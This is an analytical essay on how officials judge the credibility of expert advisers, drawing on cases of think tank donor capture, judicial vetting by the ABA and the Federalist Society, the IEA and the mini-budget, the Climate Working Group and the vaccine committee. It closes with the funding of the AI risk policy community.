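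*Nature* therefore lost a lot of trust among Trump supporters and gained almost none among Biden supporters. Perhaps Biden supporters already trusted the journal about as much as they were going to.

### A general penalty or an opponent's penalty

An organisation that looks ideological could face a general penalty from everyone, including officials who share its ideology. It could also, or instead, face an opponent's penalty, which comes only from officials on the other side.

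A penalty that all officials apply to an ideological source has a different cause from one that only its opponents apply. A general penalty makes sense if officials think the group fixed its conclusion in advance. An opponent's penalty fits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which credibility depends on the gap between the adviser's aims and the official's.

The difference between a general penalty and an opponent's penalty matters most when power changes hands. Suppose an institute that campaigns against flavoured cigarettes deals with 100 officials, of whom 60 share its outlook and 40 don't. With a general penalty, each official might rate its reports 20 points lower on a scale of 100. With an opponent's penalty, the 40 might rate them 50 points lower and the other 60 not mark them down at all. The average loss is 20 points either way. If an election then reverses the proportions, the average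 loss stays at 20 points with the general penalty but rises to 30 with the opponent's penalty.

Doberstein found that think tanks on the left and on the right both lost credibility on average. This could reflect a general penalty, but the same averages could also arise if left-leaning analysts marked down only the Fraser Institute and right-leaning analysts marked down only the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. A firmer test would be whether left-leaning analysts also rate a left-leaning think tank below a neutral one.

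There is some reason to expect career analysts to give less weight to any source they see as ideological. They have to serve whichever party wins, so a report that one side will dismiss immediately is less useful to them, even if they agree with it. They may also have seen a think tank reach the same conclusion so often that they no longer learn anything from its reports.

The evidence from Congress fits an opponent's penalty better, since committees' use of ideological think tanks depends on who is in charge. But committees may simply prefer to work with allies, without disbelieving the other side. The public experiments measured reactions more directly and mostly found an opponent's penalty. Most likely, a group seen as ideological loses some credibility with career officials of all kinds and much more with politicians on the other side, while remaining useful to politicians on its own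 side.

### Perceived ideology and actual recruitment

These studies varied or measured how ideological an organisation appears, but none varied how it recruits, so they can't show whether analysts would have believed the Fraser Institute more if they had learned that it hires people of all political views.

The institute's name could remind an analyst of its past reports or its donors, as well as its staff. She could discount a report because she has read ten others that all opposed government intervention, without knowing anything about the institute's hiring. Screening may well have helped make those reports similar, but self-selection, conformity or an instruction from the director could have done so too.

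Screening can reduce a group's credibility indirectly. A group that hires only like-minded people is more likely to publish the same kind of conclusion every time, and officials who notice may come to see it as ideological. The experiments support only the last step, in which officials discount a source because they see it as ideological.

Universities show that how ideological a source seems can differ widely from how politically uniform it is. American scientists lean heavily Democratic, yet most of the Republican elites whom Furnas and colleagues surveyed at least partly trusted them to produce unbiased knowledge. In Doberstein's experiments, Canadian analysts found a right-leaning think tank's report more credible when it carried a university's name. The analysts may know little about how professors vote. But they may also believe that universities choose professors for their expertise,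 and so have less reason to suspect even a politically uniform faculty than a think tank founded to promote a point of view.

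## How donor capture of think tanks differs from screening

An official may distrust a think tank because of its donors more than its staff. An organisation is captured when a funder's or client's interests steer its research or advice. A group that screens chooses who speaks for it, but it needn't then tell them what to say. A donor with power over a group can change what its existing staff say, and change it again if the donor's interests change. Donors can also do something very like screening by funding only people who already agree with them.

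### How money can shape research

Suppose a company that sells nicotine patches and would gain from a ban on flavoured cigarettes becomes the institute's main funder. It could start by choosing the topic. If it pays only for research on flavours, the institute will publish a lot about flavours and little about cigarette taxes, even if every report is honest. In *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, the sociologist Thomas Medvetz describes how many American think tank experts dropped their earlier topics after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and proposed "terrorism studies" instead.

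A donor can interfere with a think tank's results. *No such thing as a free donation?*, a study of nuclear weapons policy, draws on interviews with nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for funders. One former senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee's think tank closed when its biggest donor, a government that relies on nuclear deterrence, withdrew its money. The interviewee was sure the government did so because the think tank had criticized deterrence.

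Direct interference seems fairly rare, perhaps because funders seldom need it. Nearly all the analysts admitted censoring themselves. A former grant manager for a foreign ministry said recipients know they might get nothing next time if they are "very disloyal".

Finally, the company could find an institute that already supports a ban and pay for it to grow. According to the nuclear study, this kind of selection is the most important route. An analyst who defends nuclear deterrence may believe what she writes and still have her job because a funder liked her views.

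A company can change what officials read by choosing which researchers to fund, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 researchers study flavour bans, 20 in favour and 20 against, and each writes one report a year. The company then pays ten of the supporters enough to write four each. Supporters now produce 50 of the 70 reports, or 71%, though researchers are still evenly split. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by industrial selection* uses the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can similarly bias a whole scientific field without corrupting anyone in it, if researchers use a variety of methods and their profession rewards merit.

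To the official, this looks much like conclusion screening. If the company could have found ten institutes that favour a ban whether or not bans work, she learns nothing about bans from hearing all ten. Donor capture may also be harder to notice than screening by a single employer, because the institutes have different names and directors and may never have rejected an applicant for his opinions.

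The nuclear study shows that these things happen, but not how often, because the researchers didn't try to interview a representative sample. Of the 45 leading think tanks whose donors they also examined, 58% had received money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and 91% from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. But they counted every NATO member among those governments, so even a small Danish grant would count. Donor lists also don't show what effect the money had. Critics of the nuclear industry's gifts to think tanks conceded in Responsible Statecraft (2021) that they didn't know how the millions had influenced the work.

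### Corporate donations and comments to regulators

Better evidence comes from American regulation. Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. A regulator may doubt what a company says about a rule that would cost it money, and give more weight to a charity that says the same. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) investigated whether companies' donations influence what charities say.

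The study combines comments that organisations submitted between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of grants from foundations linked to large companies. It covers 892 companies that commented at least once and about 11,000 nonprofits that commented and received a grant from at least one of these foundations.

A drug company and a health charity might have a financial tie and comment on the same rules only because they both work on health. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair with itself over time. The chance that a given company and nonprofit would comment on the same rule in a given year averaged 0.175%. It was 76% higher if the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. The increase was still 46% after the researchers allowed for each company and each nonprofit being busier in some years than in others.

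In the strictest version of the analysis, grants made before a comment predicted shared commenting, but grants made just after it did not. If a lasting shared interest explained both the grants and the comments, the later grants should have predicted shared commenting too.

After a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit's comments also became more like the company's in wording. Within the same nonprofit-company pair, the increase was only about 6% of a standard deviation, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. Bertrand and colleagues found no sign that the nonprofits were using similar words to argue against the companies' positions.

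Regulators seem to have paid attention. When a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment. Agencies that often name commenters also cited the company 33% more often in these cases. These results held after the researchers controlled for the company's spending on lobbying the agency, though they had no record of its private meetings and phone calls. They also measured only the agency's explanation of the rule, so they can't say how much the rule itself changed.

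The study can't fully distinguish two explanations for the pattern. A nonprofit may have sold its opinion, or the company may have noticed that the nonprofit already agreed with it about a forthcoming rule and given it money to comment. In both cases the comment would come after the donation. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies could often target their gifts so precisely, but accept that it is possible.

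Even the second explanation is a problem for the regulator, who may take the nonprofit's decision to comment as an independent sign that the nonprofit cares about the rule. A Monsanto executive planning to fund advocates for the company's weedkiller wrote that the key was to keep Monsanto "in the background", so that people would still believe the information. A group captured in this way may not lose any credibility until someone finds out about the money.

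Most of these nonprofits were not think tanks. Those that focused on research or policy commented more than average. Donations appeared to influence them less, though this result was only marginally significant. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that politics may motivate only 6.3% of corporate giving.

### Serving donors, politicians, journalists and scholars

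Donors are only one of the groups a think tank has to please. Medvetz describes think tank experts as trying to balance the search for truth against the demands of sponsors, politicians and journalists. Politicians want advice in time for a vote, and journalists want it condensed to a sentence. An expert who satisfies them becomes better known, which makes it easier to raise money. Careful research makes those demands harder to meet, because it takes longer and may produce an answer that none of these groups wanted.

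Gonzalez Hernando and Williams observe that heavy corporate backing can weaken an organisation's credibility among scholars. They also observe that people outside universities often dismiss organisations devoted to academic work as ineffectual and too slow, so a think tank can't simply solve the problem by becoming more scholarly.

In *The Think Tank Scholar*, an interview with Bruckner (2015), Medvetz said that new think tanks must seek money that donors have earmarked. He thinks that people who depend on outside interests adapt their thinking to those interests, "wittingly or unwittingly". If so, an expert could sincerely deny that donors influence her and be wrong. The need to court donors may also affect who stays. Someone who hates doing it will probably leave, much as people leave organisations they don't fit, and the remaining staff will then seem more comfortable with the donors'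 views than the original staff were.

Medvetz thinks the resulting knowledge is often simplified or even pseudo-scientific. That is a harsh judgment on a varied group of organisations, though he exempts a few, such as the Brookings Institution, which he says can avoid disguised lobbying.

### Foreign governments and American think tanks

Brookings was at the centre of a dispute over foreign money that began in September 2014. In *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks*, a New York Times investigation, Lipton, Williams and Confessore (2014) counted at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies and officials that had given money to 28 American research organisations since 2011. The donations totalled at least $92 million over four years.

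In the clearest case, Norway agreed to pay the Center for Global Development $5 million. The project documents stated the goal of persuading American officials to double spending on protecting the world's forests, to $500 million a year. The think tank's staff may well have favoured that already. But the goal was set in advance, so a researcher who concluded halfway through that the money would do more good elsewhere would have been in an awkward position.

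Qatar agreed in 2013 to give Brookings $14.8 million over four years. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at Brookings' centre in Doha, said he learned in his job interview that he couldn't criticise the Qatari government in his papers. Brookings executives replied that strict policies protected their scholars from funders' views, and pointed to reports from the Doha centre that questioned Qatar's education reforms and criticised its support for militants in Syria. Brookings also said in a statement that the article contained "major omissions, distortions, and errors", according to KQED's *U.S. Think Tanks Influenced by Foreign Governments?* (2014).

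Part of the argument was about the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which requires groups to register with the Justice Department if foreign governments pay them to influence American policy. Three lawyers told Lipton and colleagues that Brookings and the Center for Global Development appeared to have done work for Norway that required registration. Brookings' general counsel disagreed. Inside Political Law's *FARA Again in the Spotlight* (2014) noted that the same issues were relevant to universities.

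Some officials responded by seeking disclosure. In January 2015 the House of Representatives changed its rules to require witnesses from outside government to disclose foreign government payments related to the subject of a hearing. In October 2020 the State Department asked think tanks to list foreign government funding on their websites. It said its staff could still meet think tanks that didn't disclose, but would consider disclosure when deciding whom to deal with.

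Foreign governments gave the 75 leading American foreign policy think tanks more than $25 million in 2024, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). Canada gave the most, $4.4 million, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Japan with $3.1 million each. The true total is probably higher, because about 40% of the think tanks name no donors.

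The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank that takes sides in these debates, suggests that funding might explain why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran in February 2026. But three of the think tanks it criticises for promoting the war disclose nothing about their donors, so it can't use its own data to test the suggestion for them.

There is only weak evidence that officials came to trust the exposed think tanks less. Medvetz told Bruckner in 2015 that he sensed growing scepticism in Washington. His example was a woman he had rented a room from, who worked for a non-governmental organisation and thought think tanks were full of partisan hacks. A survey of officials' trust in Brookings before and after the investigation would have been much better evidence. The investigation led to criticism, and new questions for witnesses followed within months, but neither shows that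 officials discounted what the think tanks told them.

### Evidence that separates capture from agreement

Think tank executives told Lipton and colleagues that any overlap between their scholars' views and their donors' was a coincidence. A stronger defence is that donors look for people who already agree with them. If that is true here, the patch company's grant hasn't changed the opinions of the institute's staff, and they would give the ministry the same advice without it.

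A change of position after a grant counts against this defence. Bertrand and colleagues describe several. Save the Children received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009, and abruptly stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010. In 2016 a church leader in Cleveland was the lead signatory of a letter backing a plan by the power company FirstEnergy, whose foundation gave his church $100,000 that year. He had recently expressed concerns about the plan, and members of his congregation had marched against it.

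Organisations also change their minds for good reasons, so it helps to compare those that received a grant with similar ones that did not. If both groups moved in the same direction at the same time, new evidence may have persuaded them all. Sometimes an insider confirms the donor's influence. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sent the state's regulator comments copied from the lobbying materials of a power company that had given it money. The conference's director later said that supporting the utilities had been a condition of their support.

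Findings against a funder's interest count in a group's favour if they could really hurt the funder. Qatar could probably tolerate criticism of its school reforms, but criticism of its role in Syria was more serious. Such criticism doesn't prove Ali wrong about the Doha centre's unwritten rule. He was one of the centre's first visiting fellows, and the rule may have loosened after he left or covered only some subjects.

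A group can also pass this test and lose its funding as a result. Peabody Coal stopped giving to the NAACP's St. Louis branch after the branch criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. If donors often react like this, an official who looks only at a company's current grantees will find few that have opposed its interests.

The third kind of evidence is whether a group publishes results its funder doesn't want. To judge this, an official must know which studies the group began as well as which it published. Contracts can help a little. The Center for Strategic and International Studies told Lipton and colleagues that its agreements with foreign governments give its scholars the final say over their policy positions, though it admitted that some lacked this clause. The right to reach an unwelcome conclusion is also less useful if a director can cancel the project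 first.

These tests detect pressure well but selection poorly. If the company chose the institute because its staff already wanted a ban, they won't change position after a grant, and they may publish everything they find. The official can then rule out pressure, but she still doesn't know how much weight to give their agreement.

### When one funder dominates

Donor influence is harder to detect if most of a field's money comes from one source, as can happen in a young field such as AI safety. Bertrand and colleagues' method depends on donations that start and stop. If a foundation funds the same groups every year, there are no years without its money to compare, and if it funds nearly every group in the field, there are few unfunded groups for comparison.

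A dominant funder also has more power over its grantees, even if it never uses that power. A researcher who offends one of ten funders can apply to the other nine. If there is only one, she may have to leave the field, and her colleagues know this. They might agree with the funder because they depend on its money, or it might fund them because they already agree. Either way, an outsider would see grantees who share the funder's views year after year.

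The most useful evidence would come from a change made by a funder. The MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations active in nuclear policy, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding the subject, according to *No such thing as a free donation?*. An observer could check whether its former grantees' views shifted once they had to find other donors, although some would probably leave the field instead.

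A change in the funder's position would be even more revealing. Suppose the foundation that provides all of the institute's funding turns against flavour bans. If the same staff start publishing reports against bans within a year, without new evidence about flavours, capture is the most likely explanation. If they keep supporting a ban and lose their grant, they probably believed in it all along, though the institute may still have hired them for that belief.

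## Expert groups that gained or lost standing through perceived alignment

Perceived alignment is an official's belief that a group belongs to a political camp, whether or not it does. Changes of government are useful evidence about it because the officials change while the group stays the same. If the group's standing suddenly changes too, the new officials are probably the cause.

### Two organisations that vetted American judges

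American presidents nominate federal judges, and the Senate confirms or rejects them. Since 1953 a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), a large voluntary association of lawyers, has rated candidates as well qualified, qualified or not qualified. Committee members interview each candidate, along with judges and lawyers who know the candidate's work, and assess integrity, professional competence and judicial temperament.

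The American Bar Association doesn't screen its members for worldview. Conservatives came to see it as liberal anyway, partly because it takes positions on public issues. In 1992, for example, it endorsed abortion rights.

Presidents used to send the committee the names of potential nominees before announcing them. George W. Bush ended the practice in 2001, Barack Obama revived it in 2009, and Donald Trump ended it again in 2017. The committee's standing had varied with the president's party until 2021, when Joe Biden, a Democrat, didn't restore the practice. Some of his allies worried that the ratings held back women and candidates from ethnic minorities.

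The second Trump administration went further. On 29 May 2025 the Attorney General, Pam Bondi, told the ABA that the Justice Department would no longer direct judicial nominees to sign waivers giving the ABA access to non-public information, such as bar records. Nominees would also stop answering the ABA's questionnaires and sitting for its interviews. Bondi added that the ABA could still comment on nominations "along with other activist organizations".

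The ABA's president, Bay (2025), replied that the department was blocking access to nominees for the first time in 72 years. *Trump Admin. Bars ABA From Vetting Judicial Nominees* (Brown, 2025) describes the move as a repeat of Trump's first term. But in 2017 the committee lost its advance notice of nominees, who still met with it after Trump announced their names.

Bondi cited bias in the ratings. Bay replied that the data didn't support the charge (ABA Journal, *ABA President Bay says data doesn’t support DOJ claims of bias*). Researchers have tested for bias by comparing nominees with similar careers. In 2001 the law professor James Lindgren found that Bill Clinton's appeals court nominees had much better odds of the top rating than the first President Bush's nominees with similar credentials. Michael Saks and Neil Vidmar disputed his analysis in *A Flawed Search for Bias*. *Bias and the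 Bar* (Smelcer, Steigerwalt and Vining, 2012) studied appeals court nominees from 1977 to 2008 and also found that Democratic presidents' nominees received higher ratings than similar nominees of Republican presidents.

Studies like these can compare nominees only on what public records show, such as years spent as a judge. The committee also assesses temperament through confidential interviews. A fair committee would have produced the same gap if Democratic presidents had chosen nominees whose colleagues found them more even-tempered, though it is hard to see why that would be true for three decades. The gap might also come from the lawyers the committee interviews, who could be kinder to nominees they agree with.

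The political scientist Maya Sen (2014) found that, among nominees to the district courts, women and members of minorities received lower ratings than white men with similar backgrounds. The ratings were also poor predictors of how often higher courts would later reverse a judge's decisions. If she is right, a president of either party loses little information by ignoring the committee, whatever its politics.

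### The Federalist Society

Conservative and libertarian law students founded the Federalist Society in 1982. Anyone can join, and the society takes no official position on cases or policies. But most members think judges should follow the text of the Constitution as people understood it when it was written. They share this view largely because of who chose to join, and presidents could then pick judges from the membership.

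Trump openly relied on the Federalist Society to choose judges. Leonard Leo, a longtime leader of the society, closely advised him on his Supreme Court picks (Colvin, 2025, *Trump, frustrated with some judges, lashes out at former ally*). The society "furnished most of his first-term appointments" (The Washington Times, 2025). In 2017 his White House counsel, Don McGahn, responded to critics who said Trump had outsourced the choice of judges by joking that it had been "in-sourced", since McGahn himself was a member.

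In the model of aligned advice, a president who wants conservative judges does well to rely on a network that shares that goal, such as the Federalist Society. Senators who wanted different judges did not have this reason to trust the society's recommendations.

Trump publicly broke with the society on 29 May 2025, the same day that Bondi wrote to the ABA. He complained of "bad advice" on "numerous Judicial Nominations" and called Leo a "sleazebag" who "probably hates America", according to Axios' *Trump declares war on his own judicial legacy* (2025). The US Court of International Trade had just ruled against his tariffs, and one of the judges was his own appointee.

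It was odd to blame the society for that judge, who had worked for a Democratic lawmaker and then for one of Trump's trade officials, according to The New York Times' *Trump, Bashing the Federalist Society, Asserts Autonomy on Judge Picks* (2025). By law, no more than five of that court's nine judges can belong to the same party. Trump and Leo had also fallen out directly over tariffs, and a group with ties to Leo was among those suing the administration, as ABA Journal reported. Trump may therefore have been punishing an opponent rather than reassessing an adviser.

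His complaint suggests that the network had selected people for a shared method of reading the Constitution. Those who share it can still disagree about whether a president may impose a given tariff, so the method was a poor guarantee that judges would rule for him. In the terms used for the flavour ban, the society's members resemble people who share standards of evidence more than people hired to reach a particular conclusion.

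The break also harmed members' careers less than the society's standing. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties* (2025) reports that the first five judicial nominees of Trump's second term had all been members since law school or the start of their careers. Perhaps so many conservative lawyers belong that the White House would struggle to avoid them.

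On the same day, the administration turned against both the ABA, which it considered hostile, and a network that had been its ally. Dislike of the ABA's politics can explain only the first move, but a president who wants no outside body to judge his nominees would have reason to make both.

### The Institute of Economic Affairs and the mini-budget

Liz Truss, who became Britain's prime minister on 6 September 2022, was an ally of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a think tank that has argued for free markets since 1955. She had founded a group of free-market Conservative MPs that worked with the institute. Mark Littlewood, then the IEA's director general, said she had spoken at more of its events than any other politician in the previous 12 years. Ruth Porter, a former IEA communications director, became her deputy chief of staff.

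The IEA is open about what it believes, so the people who work there largely select themselves. Truss also selected among experts. Within days of her taking office, her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, dismissed Tom Scholar, the most senior civil servant at the Treasury. Kwarteng then introduced a major package of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that assesses the government's tax and spending plans.

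He announced the package, later known as the mini-budget, on 23 September. It contained about £45 billion a year of tax cuts and no matching spending cuts. The Conservative commentator Tim Montgomerie wrote that the IEA had been advocating such policies for years and that "Britain is now their laboratory". Littlewood welcomed the plan.

Investors did not welcome Kwarteng's tax cuts, and the pound fell to a record low against the dollar on 26 September. Two days later the Bank of England began buying government bonds, because their falling prices were endangering pension funds. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts on 17 October, and Truss announced her resignation three days later.

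The IEA clearly had access, but its influence is harder to establish. Truss had believed in lower taxes for years and had just won her party's leadership by promising them. She might have announced much the same package if the institute had never offered her a platform. The institute may have mattered more in the decade before, when it gave young MPs ideas and an audience, but there is no way to test this.

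The crisis did not prove that every idea in the package was wrong. Defenders blamed the timing and the lack of spending cuts, and an IEA economist could fairly say that the government had tried only half of the institute's programme. Bank of England researchers later estimated that forced selling by pension funds accounted for at least half of the fall in bond prices, so a weakness few people had noticed made the reaction much worse.

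Rishi Sunak, who followed Truss, had warned against unfunded tax cuts when he ran against her, so he didn't need a crisis to reject the IEA's advice. A better test is whether officials who had agreed with the institute came to trust its judgment less, but its public record doesn't settle that. Littlewood, the institute's head, left at the end of 2023 and helped launch Popular Conservatism, a campaign group, with Truss, which must have strengthened the impression that he belonged to her camp.

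Parliament responded to the missing forecast with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, passed after Labour came to power. The Act lets the OBR assess major tax and spending measures even if the chancellor doesn't ask it to. Ministers can still take advice from anyone they like, but it is now harder for them to act without an assessment from a body they didn't choose for agreeing with them.

### A legal duty of balance

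American law goes further and regulates the choice of some advisers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) covers committees that federal agencies set up or use to get advice from people outside government. These committees must normally meet in public and disclose their records. Their membership must also be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and in relation to the committee's job.

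The second half of that test matters as much as the first. A committee on bridge safety needs people who understand bridges, but it doesn't need a member who doubts that steel rusts. The federal appeals court in Boston has said that an agency may choose among many points of view and many ways of balancing them. The agency also has to prevent inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who makes the appointments.

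The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) doesn't cover every group that advises the government. In 1989 the Supreme Court decided that it didn't apply to the American Bar Association's committee on judges, which the Justice Department consulted but had not created. A president can likewise take names from the Federalist Society without consulting a liberal network for balance. The law does apply when an agency assembles the group, and in 2025 two cabinet members did so in ways that led to lawsuits.

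### The Climate Working Group

In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency made its endangerment finding, which says that greenhouse gases threaten human health and welfare. Most federal limits on these gases depended on the finding, and the second Trump administration wanted to repeal it.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers to review climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five were well known for questioning mainstream conclusions about the danger of climate change. He chose them shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

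Their report came out in July 2025, and the EPA used it at once. The agency proposed the repeal partly on the grounds that it lacked information reliable enough to keep the finding. This argument relied heavily on a draft the group had sent to Wright in May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*.

There is a case for a group like this. The department said it wanted to "provide clarity and balance". If nearly all climate scientists agree, an official might reasonably pay a few informed critics to look for mistakes, and they wouldn't need to be typical. But the official would have to treat their report as the case for one side and hear the other side too. Dismissing the national assessment's authors made it harder to hear that other side. Because Wright knew the five men's views when he picked them, he learned little from their sceptical conclusions that he couldn't have predicted.

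Outside scientists objected to the selection, and more than 85 of them, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, also published a review of the report's claims that ran to over 400 pages. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine produced a 135-page report, which concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* reported that some of the Energy Department's own career scientists also criticised the group's work. These critics could check the arguments in the group's report themselves, so their rejection of it didn't depend on who had written it.

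Two advocacy organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over the selection. They alleged that the department had chosen every member for scepticism of climate science and had kept the group secret for months (Environmental Defense Fund, 2025). The department replied that FACA didn't apply because the group had met only to exchange facts or information. Judge William Young rejected this argument in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules*, 2025). By then Wright had dissolved the group.

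Young gave his final judgment on 30 January 2026. According to Friedman, Young noted that the department hadn't disputed that the group met in private and lacked balanced membership, and wrote that "these violations are now established as a matter of law". The judgment is a weak precedent on how balanced a group must be. Because the department didn't defend the group's make-up, Young never had to say how many dissenting members would have been enough.

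The remedy was also modest. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Young was satisfied that the government had repaired the harm by releasing the group's records, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that it had broken the law. He had made the department name the federal employees who reviewed the report, but his judgment didn't require anyone to withdraw the report.

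Two weeks later, the EPA voluntarily dropped the report. When it repealed the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, it said in a footnote that it was not relying on the group or its work, "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". It argued instead that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to set emission standards in response to global climate change.

The government that had picked the five authors was therefore unwilling to use their report to defend its decision. EPA officials may still have believed the report, but their lawyers may have thought a purely legal argument was safer than one that would lead judges to compare five chosen critics with the National Academies. The repeal went ahead anyway, which suggests that the group had made little difference to a policy the administration already wanted.

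### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. The law generally requires insurers to cover the vaccines the committee recommends at no cost to the patient. On 9 June 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members. He said he wanted to restore public trust, and accused the old committee of having conflicts of interest and approving any vaccine put before it.

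That was in effect a charge of conclusion screening. The old committee did screen candidates, and choosing a member took about two years, according to Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The committee advertised widely, including to 30 professional and other organisations that worked with it. Applicants supplied letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee then reviewed the applicants in depth. This process selected for expertise, and since most vaccine experts favour vaccination, most of the resulting committee did too. A critic who saw only the votes couldn't have told whether members had been chosen for their expertise or for their conclusions.

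Kennedy announced his first replacements two days after the removals. Judge Brian Murphy calculated that the search took at most four months, even if it began the day Kennedy took office. The medical groups that sued, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. The government answered that the new members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

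The new members didn't always agree. In December 2025 they voted 8 to 3 to end the recommendation that all newborns get a hepatitis B vaccine, leaving the decision to parents when the mother has tested negative for the virus. They had already downgraded the recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines and voted against thimerosal, a preservative, in flu vaccines. The government put each of these votes into effect.

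Other institutions stopped following the federal childhood vaccine recommendations. KFF counted nine states breaking with them in September 2025 and 27 in May 2026. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own advice, and medical societies published their own schedules. On the day the Academy published its schedule, Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned that doctors who departed from the official schedule might lose their protection from lawsuits. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, said in September 2025 that its members would keep covering the vaccines on the earlier federal list until the end of 2026.

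The rise from nine to 27 is not a reliable measure of lost trust in the new committee. On 5 January 2026 the government cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, on the advice of the heads of three other health agencies and without consulting the committee. A state that left after that date may have objected to the new schedule, to the way officials had bypassed the committee, or to the people on it.

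On 16 March 2026, Murphy blocked the January schedule, the committee's disputed votes and the appointments of 13 of its members. He found that the medical groups hadn't shown they were likely to win their challenge to Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines, although the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) reports the groups as saying he had overturned it. Seven weeks later, the 27 states were still following other sources. Perhaps states don't return to an adviser as soon as a court removes the advice they disliked, or perhaps they were waiting for the appeal.

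Murphy based his order on the members' expertise. He found that only six of the 15 members at the time had any meaningful experience of vaccines "even under the most generous reading", and those six included two recent appointees whom he assumed to be qualified. The others included a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a professor of operations management. He reasoned that under FACA, non-experts can't balance the points of view within an expert community because they don't represent any of them. He didn't rule on the claim that Kennedy had exerted undue influence. His order also doesn't settle whether FACA would allow a secretary to replace the committee with 15 vaccine scientists who all agreed with him.

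The government's appeal covers only the 13 members, so the blocks on the January schedule and the votes remain in place. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture" of the national immunisation system. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Chief Judge David Barron said at the hearing on 6 October 2026 that the order didn't explain why Murphy had the authority to block the appointees. The judges didn't rule that day. The committee hadn't met since March and had cancelled two meetings. If the government wins, Kennedy could rebuild the committee, but the states would still be free to ignore it.

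### Who did the choosing

The ABA, the Federalist Society and the IEA all existed before the governments that embraced or rejected them. Their standing rose and fell with the people in power, and in each case the official's reaction can be explained without reference to how the group recruited. Trump listened to the Federalist Society and Truss to the IEA because they knew what those groups stood for, and the same knowledge gave opponents a reason to stop listening.

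Wright and Kennedy chose the members themselves, so their trust in the groups is not evidence of credibility. The reactions of courts, states, scientists and medical societies are better evidence because they had no part in the selection. Most of them withheld their trust, citing the selection of members as well as the advice.

Partisanship, the obvious alternative explanation, accounts for a good deal. The states' split over vaccines largely followed party lines, and Biden had appointed Murphy. But partisanship explains the other facts less well. Ronald Reagan nominated Young, some Republican-led states also looked elsewhere for vaccine advice, and the EPA dropped the climate report even though a department in the same administration had commissioned it.

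ACIP comes closest to a natural experiment that would isolate the effect of screening, because Kennedy changed the members while the committee kept its name and legal powers. The new members didn't inherit the confidence that states had placed in their predecessors. But the members' qualifications and advice also changed within a few months, so the case can't show how much trust a committee would lose if a minister chose equally qualified people for their views and their vaccine recommendations stayed the same.

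## How the AI risk policy community recruits, and how uniform it is

Private employers and donors, many of whom came out of effective altruism (EA), hired and funded the people who warn governments about advanced AI. No minister assembled this group, whereas Wright and Kennedy picked their own advisers.

Effective altruism began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Ord and MacAskill wanted to work out which causes did the most good per dollar. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how many followers later joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought AI could either help humanity enormously or destroy it. Many chose to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced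 systems obedient to human instructions and values.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the movement's dominant grant-maker. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 it made grants of roughly $840 million, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an essay by a critic of the movement. Nearly $490 million of this, or 58%, went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. These figures show how much the funder prioritizes AI safety, but not what share of the field's money it provides, which also depends on what others spend.

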